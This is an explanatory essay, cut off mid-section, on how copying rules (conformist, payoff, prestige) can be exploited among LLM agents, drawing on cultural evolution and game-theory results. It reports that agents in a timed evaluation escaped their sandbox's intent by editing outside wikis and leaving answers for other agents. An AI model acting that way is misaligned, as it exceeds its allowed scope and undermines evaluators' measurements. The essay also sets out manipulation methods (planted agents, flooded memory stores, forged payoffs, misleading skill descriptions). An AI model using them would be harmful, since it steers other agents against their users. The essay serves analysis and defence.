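# How copying strategies can be exploited in populations of AI agents

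## Copying rules, and how AI agents come to copy one another

Social learning is learning from what others do or produce, while individual learning is learning by one's own trial and error. People, many animals and AI agents do both. AI agents are programs, built on large language models, that carry out tasks by browsing, running code and exchanging text. Researchers in cultural evolution, which studies how habits, tools and words spread and change as individuals copy them, have described rules by which learners decide whom and what to copy. A learner might follow the majority, or copy whoever earns the most or whoever others look up to. Each rule depends on a cue, a visible sign such as the number of users an option has, so an agent that can alter the cue can steer the learners who rely on it. Researchers have long asked how far people and animals can be steered this way and how much it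 harms them, and have recently begun to ask the same about AI agents that read one another's messages, notes and files.

### What copying saves and what it risks

The main argument for copying is that it gives an animal the results of trial and error without the search. Kendal, Boogert and colleagues (2018) point out in *Social Learning Strategies*, a review of the field, that trial and error takes time and energy and can expose an animal to predators. But Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues (2011) warn in *Cognitive culture* that copied information may be outdated, misleading or inappropriate.

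*Model 18*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, compares individual learning with copying. Every agent starts with a fitness of 1 and gains another 1 if it behaves correctly. An individual learner loses 0.2 by searching and finds the correct behaviour half the time, so its expected fitness is 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. A social learner copies a random member of the previous generation and loses no fitness by doing so. If a share q of that generation behaves correctly, and the environment has not changed since, the social learner's expected fitness is 1 + q. Copying therefore beats searching whenever q is above 0.3, even if most demonstrators (the agents being copied) are wrong.

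With the same figures, copying fails when the environment changes, because everything the previous generation knew becomes incorrect and the copier gets only 1. Copying can also fail when the demonstrator's situation differs from the copier's, since a behaviour can be right for one and wrong for the other. Planted information lowers q. If four of ten visible demonstrators are correct, copying yields 1.4. A strategic agent, meaning one that chooses what copiers see in order to change what they do, then adds four demonstrators that all show the wrong behaviour. Now only four in fourteen, or 0.29, are correct, so copying yields 1.29 and the copier would have done slightly better by searching. Unlike a change in the environment, a strategic agent can study the copiers' rule before deciding what to plant.

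Copying also depends on some individuals searching for themselves. When individuals copy freely, the population's average fitness is no higher than if everyone had searched, a result known as Rogers' paradox. For these reasons, Kendal and colleagues write, indiscriminate copying is rarely beneficial, and theory predicts that learners will be selective. In *Learning Together, Better, Faster*, Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) count at least 25 distinct rules for copying selectively that researchers have documented. Researchers disagree about where these rules come from. Some treat them as fixed rules of thumb and others as rational inference from evidence. Barfuss and colleagues side with a growing group who think learners acquire them through reward, by associating social cues with good outcomes. The reward account is the natural starting point for AI agents. Developers do not normally write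 a copying rule into a language model, so any rule it follows is a by-product of its training and the text in its context, and researchers have to measure it.

### Four copying rules

Most of the argument about exploitation depends on four copying rules. Each is described for two options, A and B, where p is the share of demonstrators using A and p′ is the share using A among learners who have just copied.

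Proportional copying, or unbiased copying, is the plainest. The learner picks one demonstrator at random and does what it does, so

p′ = p.

If 60 of 100 visible agents use A, a learner adopts A with probability 0.6, and the expected share stays at 0.6. In a small group, the actual share drifts by chance, and the rule does not return it to 0.6. Rendell and colleagues note that this drift describes the turnover of baby names and pet breeds rather well.

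Conformist bias makes learners adopt the more common option more often than its share of the population. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson introduced the standard model in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), and *Model 5*, from the same tutorial, derives it step by step. Each learner looks at three demonstrators drawn at random, the smallest number that can split into a majority and a minority. If all three agree, the learner copies them. If two show A and one shows B, the learner adopts A with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. If only one shows A, the probability is 1/3 − D/3. The calculation below uses p = 0.6 and D = 0.5.

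| Demonstrators showing A | Chance of drawing that sample | Probability of adopting A | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ = 0.216 | 1 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 3p²(1−p) = 0.432 | 2/3 + D/3 = 0.833 | 0.360 |
| 1 | 3p(1−p)² = 0.288 | 1/3 − D/3 = 0.167 | 0.048 |
| 0 | (1−p)³ = 0.064 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.624. For any p and D, the same sum simplifies to

p′ = p + D p(1−p)(2p−1),

which gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.624 again. The factor (2p−1) is positive when A has more than half and negative when it has less, so an option at 0.4 falls to 0.376. A gain of 2.4 points looks modest, but it compounds: the share goes from 0.624 to 0.653 in the next round and to 0.688 in the one after. Left alone, the population ends up all A or all B. An even split is a balance point from which any nudge tips it one way or the other.

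A learner has a conformist bias in this sense only if it adopts the majority option more often than that option's share of the population. If 60% of the population uses an option, a learner that adopts it 60% of the time is copying proportionally, even though it usually does what most others do. Adopting it more than 60% of the time is conformist, and this excess makes a slim lead grow until the option dominates the population.

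The three-demonstrator model handles only two options. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026), a textbook chapter, gives a formula for more than two, with diners choosing among restaurants as its running example. The probability that the next diner picks a given restaurant is its number of guests plus one, all raised to a power α, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all restaurants. With six guests at one restaurant and four at another, the next diner picks the fuller one with probability 7/12 (0.58) if α = 1 and 49/74 (0.66) if α = 2.

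Both proportional copying and conformist bias depend on a count, either of the individuals who show a behaviour or of the times it appears. Kendal and colleagues say it is hotly debated which count learners use, and cite experiments in which children and chimpanzees preferred a behaviour that three individuals had each shown over one that a single individual had shown three times. A learner that counts appearances is easy to fool, because an AI agent can post the same message fifty times. Counting accounts is only somewhat safer, because the agent can also open fifty accounts.

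Payoff bias replaces the count with a result. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, give a widely used form of it. Two individuals drawn at random compare payoffs, and the learner takes over its peer's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−s × payoff gap)),

where the gap is the peer's payoff minus the learner's own and s (they write β) sets how much the gap counts. If the peer earns 3, the learner earns 1 and s = 1, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. With s = 0.1 it drops to 0.55, hardly better than a coin toss. As s grows very large the learner always copies the better earner and never the worse one. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses this formula with s = 1 to decide which language models and attitudes spread through simulated populations. The experimenters impose the rule there, so the work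 is no evidence that language models follow it when left to themselves.

The formula assumes that the learner knows a peer's true payoff. A real learner sees only the payoff the peer reports, so a peer that earns 1 but reports 3 is copied with probability 0.88, compared with 0.5 if it had reported honestly.

Payoff bias has another weakness, even when payoffs are reported truthfully. Learners often cannot tell which part of a successful demonstrator's behaviour made it successful, so they copy all of it. *Model 4*, also from the tutorial, simulates 10,000 agents that choose demonstrators in proportion to their payoffs. Trait A raises an agent's payoff by 10%, and only 1% of agents have it at the start. A separate trait, X, has no effect on payoff, but in the first generation nearly all the agents with A happen to have X as well. As A takes over the population, X spreads with it to very nearly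 the same level. Cultural evolutionists call this hitch-hiking. The tutorial's everyday example is a fan who copies a footballer's tattoos. Similarly, an agent that copies a whole file of instructions because it works may also copy lines that contribute nothing to its success, and someone else may have written those lines for their own purposes.

Prestige bias weights demonstrators by their standing, meaning the deference or attention that others pay them. If demonstrator i has standing wᵢ, the learner copies it with probability

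wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

If nine demonstrators with a standing of 1 use B and one with a standing of 6 uses A, a learner that copies in proportion to standing adopts A with probability 6/15 = 0.4, although only a tenth of the demonstrators it sees use A. The idea goes back to *The evolution of prestige*, in which Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argued that natural selection first favoured learners who could pick out and copy the most successful individuals. In their account, those learners then evolved a disposition to flatter and defer to the individuals they copied, which gained them the close and prolonged contact that good copying requires. A newcomer can then use this deference to judge who is worth copying without having seen any results.

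That convenience makes standing a less reliable sign of skill. In one of the studies that Kendal and colleagues review, Fijian villagers trust a successful yam grower's advice about medicinal plants. Children choosing between two unfamiliar adults copy the one who gets more attention from other people. Standing also comes partly from earlier copying, because a demonstrator that gets some attention early, for whatever reason, looks more worth copying to the next learner.

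### What counts as exploiting a copying rule

A copying rule is exploitable when a strategic agent can use it to get copiers to act in ways that benefit the agent and harm themselves. There are three possible baselines for judging harm, and they can easily lead to different conclusions.

One is that the copier earns less than the strategic agent. Suppose, on the scale of the model above, that a strategic agent publishes a procedure worth 1.6 to anyone who copies it, and collects a hidden commission that brings its own earnings to 2. The copier earns less, but it would have made only 1.3 by searching, so copying may not have harmed it.

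A more serious accusation is that the copier earns less than it would have earned alone. If it would have earned 1.3 alone and the published procedure is worth 1.1, it loses 0.2 by copying. This accusation doesn't depend on the strategic agent's own earnings, though they explain its motive.

The remaining harm falls on the group, which may settle on a worse option than it could have had. Every agent might adopt the procedure worth 1.6 while another, worth 2, goes unused. The population then earns 0.4 less per agent than it could have, even though no copier does worse than a solo searcher and no agent need have earned more than another. Ruling out one of these three harms does not rule out the other two, and some well-known defences of copying rule out only one.

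Measuring how much a population loses by copying instead of learning alone requires counting the work of discovery, which copiers skip. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) compares a population of language-model agents that can observe their peers with the same population when observation is switched off. It counts all tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, and that users pay for), including those used to discover what other agents later copied, and compares rewards at equal total token use. Even with no strategic agent present, the copying population of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, earned about half as much reward per token as its solo counterpart. Such a shortfall is therefore evidence of exploitation only if it appears or widens once a strategic agent enters.

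### The channels between AI agents

AI agents copy readily. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports that when networked players guessed locations over repeated rounds, its default language-model agents copied at a mean rate of 77%, compared with 54% for human participants. Agents can also copy each other's text word for word, without the errors that come from imitating a craft by eye. In a fleet, meaning many agents that can see some of each other's outputs and often run the same model, copying happens by four main routes, which display different cues.

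The most direct way AI agents come to copy one another is by seeing text that other agents have written when they act. A natural experiment took place in May and June 2026, when agents from OpenAI's evaluation infrastructure made about fifteen thousand edits to a few small German wikis. Each agent was working through a timed series of questions in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and had found that the wikis accepted edits from inside it. Agents that were further along left notes on questions and answers for those behind them. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the complete record in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. An agent could look in only two places, the page it was editing and the list of latest edits. When it chose a page, a username and a wording, it picked each option with a probability close to that option's share of what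 it could see.

The cue in this channel is visible share, meaning a page's share of the screen at that moment, which differs from its popularity. The chance that a newcomer picked a page rose about eightfold as the page's presence in the last hundred edits went from one line to ten, with the number of earlier writers held roughly constant. With presence held roughly constant, extra writers beyond the first few made no difference. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first, or writes while the others are quiet, sets the convention for later arrivals without needing access to the models or their prompts. The logs do not record what any agent read, so the finding is that exposure predicts behaviour, and that may be enough for a strategic agent to exploit.

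AI agents also read one another's text outside shared workspaces. Barfuss and colleagues give the example of online reviews, which AI systems increasingly write, summarise and moderate. Other AI agents then consult these reviews when they book a hotel or buy a product for someone.

Shared memory lets behaviour spread between agents that never run at the same time. The wikis served as an improvised shared memory, because an agent was typically active there for about two hours and remembered nothing afterwards, but its pages stayed up for about two weeks before the moderator removed them. Developers also build such memories deliberately. Jha and colleagues mention systems that pass knowledge between agents through shared repositories of trajectories, the step-by-step records of earlier runs. If each run is stored with its score, later agents can choose what to copy by payoff. If the store holds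 only transcripts, they must again rely on visible share, which here means a behaviour's share of the entries that the search function returns. An agent that can flood the store or tune its entries to common searches therefore controls much of that share.

Of the channels through which agents copy one another, skill files display the most information. A skill file is a written procedure that an agent reads when doing a task and that other agents can copy. The format comes from Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which describes skills as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that agents find and load as needed. Anthropic made it an open standard in December 2025, and public registries grew quickly. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, counted 2,179 listings on the registry skills.sh on 16 January 2026 and 40,285 on 5 February.

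Skill registries display several cues that a learner can use to choose what to copy. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, describes marketplaces where one user's skills are listed, reviewed, ranked and adopted by others. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a security study of 6,309 listings on two registries, reports that skillsmp shows a count of stars and ClawHub a count of downloads. Downloads track adoption, so a learner that goes by them is following the crowd. Stars are closer to a sign of approval, and going by them is a form of prestige bias. Neither count measures how well the skill performs. In the experiments of Jha and colleagues, by contrast, an agent that observes a peer receives the peer's skill together with the reward it has just earned, which is the information that payoff bias requires.

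Even a simple count of listings can mislead, because a script can make an option look common in a registry by copying it. Of the skills that Ling and colleagues collected, 46.3% shared a name with at least one other listing, and a few names appeared more than a hundred times. They attribute this to reposting or automated publication from templates.

Star and download counts can influence whoever installs a skill, whether a person or an agent, but an agent may not see them when it later chooses which skill to use for a task. Agent Skills, the standard's website, explains that an agent at start-up loads only the name and description of each available skill, and reads the full instructions once a task matches the description. The agent therefore chooses based on a summary written by the skill's own author.

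Training is the slowest channel. When a developer trains a model on text that other models wrote, the new model picks up their habits without any agent reading a message or opening a file. The cue is frequency in the training data, unless the developer filters or ranks the texts first. Ranking by human judges adds approval as a cue, and Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose studying this as a form of cultural selection acting on AI. They also describe a longer loop, in which AI systems learn from data that people produce, change how people behave, and so shape the data from which later systems learn. Their article sets out a research agenda and does not measure either process. Training also differs from the other channels in that a model keeps what it learned from a planted wiki page even after a moderator deletes the page.

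## The case that copiers are hard to exploit

Two results suggest that copiers are hard to exploit, even though a strategic agent can mislead them by adding demonstrators that show the wrong behaviour. In a computer tournament, strategies that copied whoever they happened to see beat strategies that searched on their own. And a theorem in game theory shows that in many two-player games, even an opponent who can predict a copier's every move can get only slightly ahead of it.

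### The social learning strategies tournament

*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell et al., 2010) describes a contest with a €10,000 prize for the best strategy for deciding when to copy. Rendell and colleagues modeled it on the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s to study cooperation. They received 104 entries, mostly from academics. School pupils wrote three of the entries, one of which came tenth.

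Each simulation had 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours. The payoffs came from an exponential distribution, so most behaviours paid little and a few paid a lot. In every round each payoff had a small chance (1% in the first stage) of changing to a new random value, which made old knowledge unreliable. An agent could make one of three moves per round:

- Innovate told the agent the exact payoff of a random behaviour that it did not yet know.
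- Observe showed it what another agent, picked at random, was doing and earning. In the first stage there was a 5% chance of picking up the wrong behaviour, and the payoff came with random error.
- Exploit performed a behaviour the agent already knew and collected the payoff. No other move earned anything.

Innovate and Observe each take one round, in which the agent earns nothing. *Near-Optimal Play in a Social Learning Game* (Carr, Raboin and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the trade-off between learning and performing with two agents and payoffs that never change. The first agent innovates once, finds a behaviour worth 3 and performs it for the rest of its life. The second innovates twice, finding behaviours worth 8 and 5, then wastes a round observing the first agent, from which it can learn only the behaviour worth 3. From round 4 it performs the behaviour worth 8. After round 4 the first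 agent has averaged 2.25 per round and the second 2, but after round 5 the second leads by 3.2 to 2.4.

Each round, every agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying. Replacements usually inherited a living agent's strategy, and agents with a higher average income were more likely to pass theirs on. A strategy's score was its average share of the population near the end of a run. Entries first competed in pairs, and the ten best then competed together under a wide range of conditions.

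The winner was discountmachine, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap. It and the entries ranked second, fourth and sixth all used Observe for at least 95% of their learning moves. When the organisers rewrote discountmachine so that it could learn only through Innovate, it came last of the ten. In a direct contest with the original, the rewritten version established itself only when the probability of payoffs changing reached 50% per round.

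Much of the winner's skill lay in judging when its knowledge had gone stale. If it had last seen a behaviour pay w, and that was i rounds ago, it estimated the present payoff as

w(1 − c)ⁱ + m(1 − (1 − c)ⁱ),

where c is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in any one round and m is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. With c = 0.05 and m = 2, a behaviour that paid 10 ten rounds ago has an estimated value of 6.8, and after fifty rounds the estimate is down to 2.6. The runner-up used the same formula. The winner also discounted copied information more heavily when the environment was changing fast, and it weighed the future gain from learning against the income it would give up. But it had no way of choosing whom to copy. Agents in the tournament could not identify one another, so no strategy could favour a skilled or prestigious demonstrator.

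### Why copying at random worked

Rendell and colleagues attribute the success of copying to the demonstrators. An agent that plays Exploit usually performs the best behaviour it knows, so it unintentionally filters out worse behaviours for the agents that copy it.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose payoffs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Innovate then finds a behaviour worth 1 on average. The better of two random behaviours is worth 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 on average, and the best of five is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28. So a copier that watches a random agent perform the best of its five behaviours sees, on average, a behaviour worth more than twice what it would find by searching.

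Filtering helps even more when the learner already knows a good behaviour. If its best behaviour has a payoff of 2, Innovate finds a better one with probability e⁻², or 0.14. The best of five random behaviours exceeds 2 with probability 0.52. In the first stage of the tournament, however, 53% of Observe moves added nothing new, mostly because the agent already knew the behaviour it saw. If those failures occurred at random, the chance of an improvement would fall from 0.52 to about 0.24, still well above Innovate's 0.14.

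To test the explanation, the organisers ran simulations in which copiers could not benefit from filtering, and social learning did poorly. Removing other kinds of help made much less difference, and copying strategies still won when Observe revealed nothing about payoffs or often returned the wrong behaviour. The organisers conclude that learners may not need to judge critically when to copy, provided that the individuals they copy have chosen the best of at least two options. Earlier theory had held that such judgement was necessary.

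A later tournament let agents improve behaviours as well as learn them. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024) reports that simple copying entries thrived once the population had refined its behaviour to a high level, and concludes that complex culture favours "blind imitation and hyper-credulity". This follows from the filtering argument, because credulity does little harm when nearly every behaviour available to copy is good.

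In the original tournament, the copiers, if anything, exploited the other agents. Heavy copiers spread by relying on other agents' discoveries, which lowered the whole population's average payoff. Strategies that did well in competition tended to produce low average payoffs when every agent in a population used them. When the ten finalists competed together, the population also earned less on average than some of the lower-ranked strategies earned alone. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, add that even copying errors were a valuable source of new behaviours. When the chance of copying a wrong behaviour was set to zero, populations with more social learning had lower average fitness. They also found that populations that copied more knew more behaviours and kept them for longer, though they performed fewer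 of them at any one time. This reserve of behaviours let them adapt quickly when payoffs changed.

### Heyes's objection

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes that the tournament compared copying with trial and error. In *Blackboxing* (2016), she points out that Innovate gave an agent perfect knowledge of a behaviour's payoff, apparently without the agent having to perform it. No form of individual learning known to psychologists works like that. The organisers did not count Exploit as learning, but it had all the features of trial and error, because the agent performed an action, experienced the result and corrected its record if the payoff differed from what it expected.

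Whether copying correlates with success depends on how copying is counted. Take an agent that lives for 100 rounds and spends nine on Observe, one on Innovate and ninety on Exploit. Its learning is 90% social by the organisers' count, which leaves out Exploit moves, but 9% social by Heyes's count, which includes them. When Heyes plotted the entries' scores against Observe's share of all moves, the shares were low and the positive correlation disappeared. The few strategies that observed most seemed, if anything, to do worse. Heyes does not conclude that individual learning is better, since that would require at least separating the Exploit moves that tested copied behaviours from those that tested innovated ones. Heyes would prefer a new tournament with more realistic assumptions.

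The recount weakens the case for Observe over Innovate less than it might seem to. Only Exploit earns income, so any strategy that spends many rounds learning gives up income, and the organisers found that a larger share of learning moves of either kind lowered the score. Heyes's plot doesn't separate this loss from any benefit of copying. The plot also doesn't affect the result for discountmachine, which lost its place when it was rewritten to innovate instead of observe.

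But the objection does change what the tournament implies about exploitation, because the winning copiers trusted a copied behaviour only until they tried it. An agent that copied a bad behaviour discovered that it was worthless the first time it performed it, lost a round or two, and could return to the best of its other behaviours. So its safety came partly from filtering by others and partly from its own trial and error. Trial and error doesn't protect a copier that cannot measure its own results or that suffers serious harm on the first try.

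### An opponent who knows everything

Nobody in the tournament was trying to mislead the copiers, but *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) studies a copier whose opponent tries only to earn more than it does. The idea came from an earlier experiment in which people played a market game against computers programmed with different learning rules. On average, people easily beat every program except one, which copied whichever player had just earned more.

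The theorem concerns two players who repeatedly play a symmetric game, in which both have the same actions and the same payoffs. Let π(x, y) be the payoff to a player who chooses x while the other chooses y. The copier, or imitator, follows the imitate-the-best rule, which is the extreme form of payoff bias. If its opponent earned strictly more in the last round, the copier switches to the opponent's last action. Otherwise, it repeats its own.

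The relative payoff game replaces each payoff with the lead it gives over the other player:

Δ(x, y) = π(x, y) − π(y, x).

The opponent tries to maximize the sum of its leads over all rounds. It knows the imitator's rule and first action, looks infinitely far ahead and never makes a mistake. These assumptions are extreme, but they make the result more general because no weaker opponent can do better.

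Duersch and colleagues distinguish two degrees of safety for imitation. The weaker is that imitation is not subject to a money pump, meaning that the opponent's total lead can't grow without limit, though it may exceed the largest lead possible in a single round. The stronger is that imitation is essentially unbeatable, meaning that the total lead never exceeds that single-round maximum, however long the game lasts.

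Their main theorem covers games with a finite number of actions. In these games, imitation is subject to a money pump if and only if the relative payoff game contains a generalised rock-paper-scissors game. This is a set of actions in which every action loses to another in the set.

To prove one half of the result, suppose such a set exists and the imitator starts inside it. The opponent plays the action that beats the imitator's current one, and the imitator copies it. The opponent then plays the action that beats that one, and can keep winning every round this way.

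The other half starts from the fact that the opponent never needs to lose a round. It can tie instead by matching the imitator's action, and the imitator keeps the same action after either result. Ties can be left out too, since they don't change the imitator's action. Only wins remain, and after each one the imitator switches to the action that just beat it. To win again, the opponent must find an action that beats its own previous one. Because the number of actions is finite, it can keep doing this forever only by returning to an action it has already used. The actions from one use to the next form a loop in which each is beaten by the one after it, which is a generalised rock-paper-scissors game. Without such a loop, the opponent eventually runs out of wins and its total lead stops growing.

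Ordinary rock-paper-scissors is an example of the pump. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so each round the opponent wins puts it 2 points further ahead of the copier.

| Round | Imitator | Opponent | Opponent's lead this round | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Paper (copied) | Scissors | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Scissors (copied) | Rock | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | Rock (copied) | Paper | 2 | 8 |

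After round 3 the imitator is back where it began, and the cycle repeats.

### Unbeatable but not unharmed

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both go straight, each gets 0.

Suppose the imitator starts by swerving and the opponent goes straight. The opponent earns 4 to the imitator's 1, a lead of 3. In round 2 the imitator copies the opponent and goes straight. If the opponent now swerves, it earns 1 to the imitator's 4 and loses its lead. If it goes straight, both get 0 and the lead stays at 3. The imitator will never swerve again, because an opponent that swerves while the imitator goes straight earns less than the imitator and so isn't copied. The opponent therefore cannot gain on the imitator again, which makes imitation essentially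 unbeatable.

What the imitator earns is another matter. The table follows three plans for the opponent over ten rounds.

| Opponent's plan | Opponent's total | Imitator's total | Opponent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always go straight | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Go straight once, then always swerve | 13 | 37 | −24 |

An opponent that wants the largest lead goes straight every time, and the imitator copies it, so both players earn nothing from round 2 onwards. The imitator ends up only 3 behind its opponent but 29 short of what it would have earned if both had kept swerving. It would also have done better by trial and error, because a player experimenting on its own would soon discover that swerving earns 1 a round against an opponent that always goes straight. The theorem therefore limits how far a copier can fall behind the strategic agent, but not how much it loses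 compared with learning alone, or how badly both players do.

The opponent gives up much of its own income to do this. Duersch and colleagues point out that an opponent that cares about its own income would do best to swerve in every round, and then both players earn exactly the same. So the imitator suffers this damage in chicken only if the opponent gains something outside the game from the imitator's losses, as a firm might if it hopes to drive a rival out of business.

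The theorem covers many games, including every symmetric game with two actions. Such a game cannot contain a loop, because if the first action beats the second, the second cannot also beat the first. Imitation is therefore essentially unbeatable in all of these games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The same holds for many games with more actions, such as contributions to a public good, arms races and a simple Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. For some others, such as bargaining over a fixed sum, the paper proves only that there is no money pump. Duersch and colleagues also acknowledge that games with loops are more than special cases, since games with and without loops are both generic, meaning that small changes in the payoffs do not usually move a game from one class to the other.

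The protection also depends on how the rule treats ties. An imitator that copies after a tie can be vulnerable where one that copies only when its opponent earned more is safe. Duersch and colleagues give the example of two firms with equal costs that sell the same product, where the cheaper firm gets all the customers. The imitator starts by charging exactly its cost, and its opponent sets a high price and sells nothing, so neither makes a profit. If the imitator copies after this tie, it raises its price, and the opponent can undercut it profitably, round after round, until the price is back at cost. Then the opponent raises its price and repeats the cycle.

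### Tit-for-tat and larger groups

Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last action whatever it earned. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, prove that it is essentially unbeatable if and only if the game is an exact potential game. For symmetric two-player games, this amounts to saying that each action x has a fixed score f(x) and that a player's lead is always the difference between the two scores:

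Δ(x, y) = f(x) − f(y).

An example shows why this protects a copier. Suppose three actions score 1, 4 and 6, and the copier starts at 1. The opponent can play the action that scores 4 and gain 3, then play the one that scores 6 and gain 2. Its total gain is 5, the same as if it had gone straight to 6. To gain more, it must first bring the copier back down, and against tit-for-tat it can do that only by playing a low-scoring action itself and losing what it gained. The same argument applies to imitate-the-best, whose user never follows its opponent down.

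Without fixed scores, copying indiscriminately is riskier than copying only better earners. Duersch and colleagues construct a game in which A beats B by 1, C beats A by 1 and C beats B by 10. These wins don't form a loop, so a player who copies only better earners reaches C and stays there. Tit-for-tat, which always copies the opponent's last move, can be exploited repeatedly. If it starts with A, the opponent plays B and loses by 1, plays C against the copied B and wins by 10, then plays A against the copied C and loses by 1. Tit-for-tat then copies A, so the opponent can repeat the sequence and gain 8 each time.

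Some more sophisticated learners are easier to beat than imitators. A learner that predicts its opponent's next move and chooses the best reply can be beaten by an opponent that refuses to change its move. Suppose two firms can produce at a cost of 10 per unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If the opponent produces 45 units every round, the learner's best reply is 22.5 units. The learner then earns 506.25 per round while the opponent earns 1,012.50, so the gap between their total profits keeps growing. An imitator would copy the 45 units, which would push the price down to 10 and leave both firms with no profit. This would stop the gap from growing, but the imitator would earn 506.25 less per round than the learner.

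Adding a third player can make an imitator exploitable. In *Unbeatable Imitation*, Duersch and colleagues put two cooperating opponents in a market with an imitator that copies whichever firm earned most.

| Round | Output: imitator, A, B | Price | Profit: imitator, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 22.5, 22.5 | 55 | 0, 1,012.50, 1,012.50 |
| 2 | 22.5, 0, 68 | 9.50 | −11.25, 0, −34 |
| 3 | 0, 22.5, 22.5 | 55 | 0, 1,012.50, 1,012.50 |
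| 4 | 22.5, 68, 0 | 9.50 | −11.25, −34, 0 |

In round 2, firm B floods the market so that everyone who produces makes a loss. Firm A produces nothing, so it loses nothing and is the most successful firm. The imitator copies it by shutting down, which leaves A and B to share the market in round 3. In round 4, A and B swap roles. Over the four rounds, each of them earns 1,991 and the imitator loses 22.50. The scheme requires coordination, which is no obstacle in a fleet where one operator controls several of the agents that a copier sees.

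Copying can be safe even in larger groups. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (Ueda, 2023) defines a class of games, for any number of players, in which an imitator's long-run average payoff is at least as high as anyone else's. In these games, every set of actions includes one that never earns its user less than the other players get, as long as everyone chooses from that set. The imitator eventually settles on an action at least as strong as any that the others keep using. For games outside the class, Ueda proves that imitation can lose if players who choose different actions never earn the same amount. Whether imitation can lose in every game outside the class is still an open question.

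In Ueda's example, a public goods game, imitation again protects the imitator but can leave everyone worse off. Four players can each contribute 1 to a pot, which the game doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone contributes, each gains 1. If one player keeps its money, it gains 1.50 and the others gain 0.50 each. An imitator among them then stops contributing and never resumes, because a player who contributes can never earn more than one who does not. The defector stays ahead of the imitator by only one round's difference, which vanishes in the long-run average. If the other three players are all imitators, one defection ends contributions for good and everyone earns 0 from then on.

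### What both results assume

Both results assume that agents cannot misrepresent their payoffs. In the theorem, the imitator decides whether to copy by comparing its true payoff with its opponent's, so an opponent that could forge its payoff could influence when the imitator copies. The tournament result depends less on this assumption, because copying strategies did well even with no payoff information. The payoffs observed in the tournament contained errors, but these were random and favoured no particular behaviour.

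Copiers in the tournament relied more on demonstrators that did not choose actions for their effect on observers. An agent could show a behaviour only by playing Exploit, which gave it that behaviour's payoff. Showing something worse than its best would have lowered its payoff, and with it the chance to pass on its strategy. The theorem does allow an opponent to choose actions for their effect on the imitator, but that opponent must also play each action and accept the payoff. An AI agent, however, can publish a skill file without ever using it. It then loses almost nothing by setting a bad example, so demonstrators may no longer filter out bad behaviours for copiers.

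Both results also assume that a behaviour has the same payoff for the copier as for the demonstrator. In the tournament, each behaviour had the same payoff for everyone at any given moment, and the theorem applies only to symmetric games. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (Ueda, 2025) examines what happens when a player copies someone in the same role in another group. In one example, an employee who decides how much apple juice to produce copies a colleague who decides how much orange juice to produce, and each faces a different competitor. An agent that takes a skill file from an agent doing similar work elsewhere is in much the same position.

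Ueda proves that copying is unbeatable here only if the payoff of every action doesn't depend on what the other players in the group do. In one of his games, an action has a payoff of 1 against one move by the competitor and −1 against another. If the colleague's competitor keeps making the first move and the copier's keeps making the second, the copier's payoff is 2 lower than the colleague's in every round. This can happen even if the copier copies perfectly, the colleague's payoff is genuine and nobody tries to mislead the copier. Ueda also finds that adding some exploration can make imitation unbeatable in games where pure imitation loses.

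## Following the majority when some of its members are planted

A strategic agent can steer a learner with a conformist bias just by making its option look common, without forging a result or out-earning anyone. The direct way to do this is to plant committed agents, which always show that option whatever the others do.

When no demonstrators are planted, following the majority is often sensible. If 60% of demonstrators have found the better of two options, a learner that copies the majority of three random demonstrators finds it with probability 0.648. In *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016) give two conditions for this benefit: demonstrators must tend to choose what is best for them, and the same option must be best for the learner. Planted agents committed to the worse option undermine the first condition. If they reduce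 the share showing the better option to 45%, the same learner finds it with probability 0.425, compared with 0.45 if it copied one demonstrator at random.

Not everyone is a conformist in this strict sense. When Efferson and colleagues gave learners only other people's choices as information, a few tended to follow the majority, but most did not respond systematically to those choices. The strength of the bias therefore has to be measured for each population, and it largely determines how many planted agents an attack needs.

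### How many planted agents it takes

The calculation below adds committed agents to the three-demonstrator model, where D is the strength of the conformist bias. It does not come from a published study.

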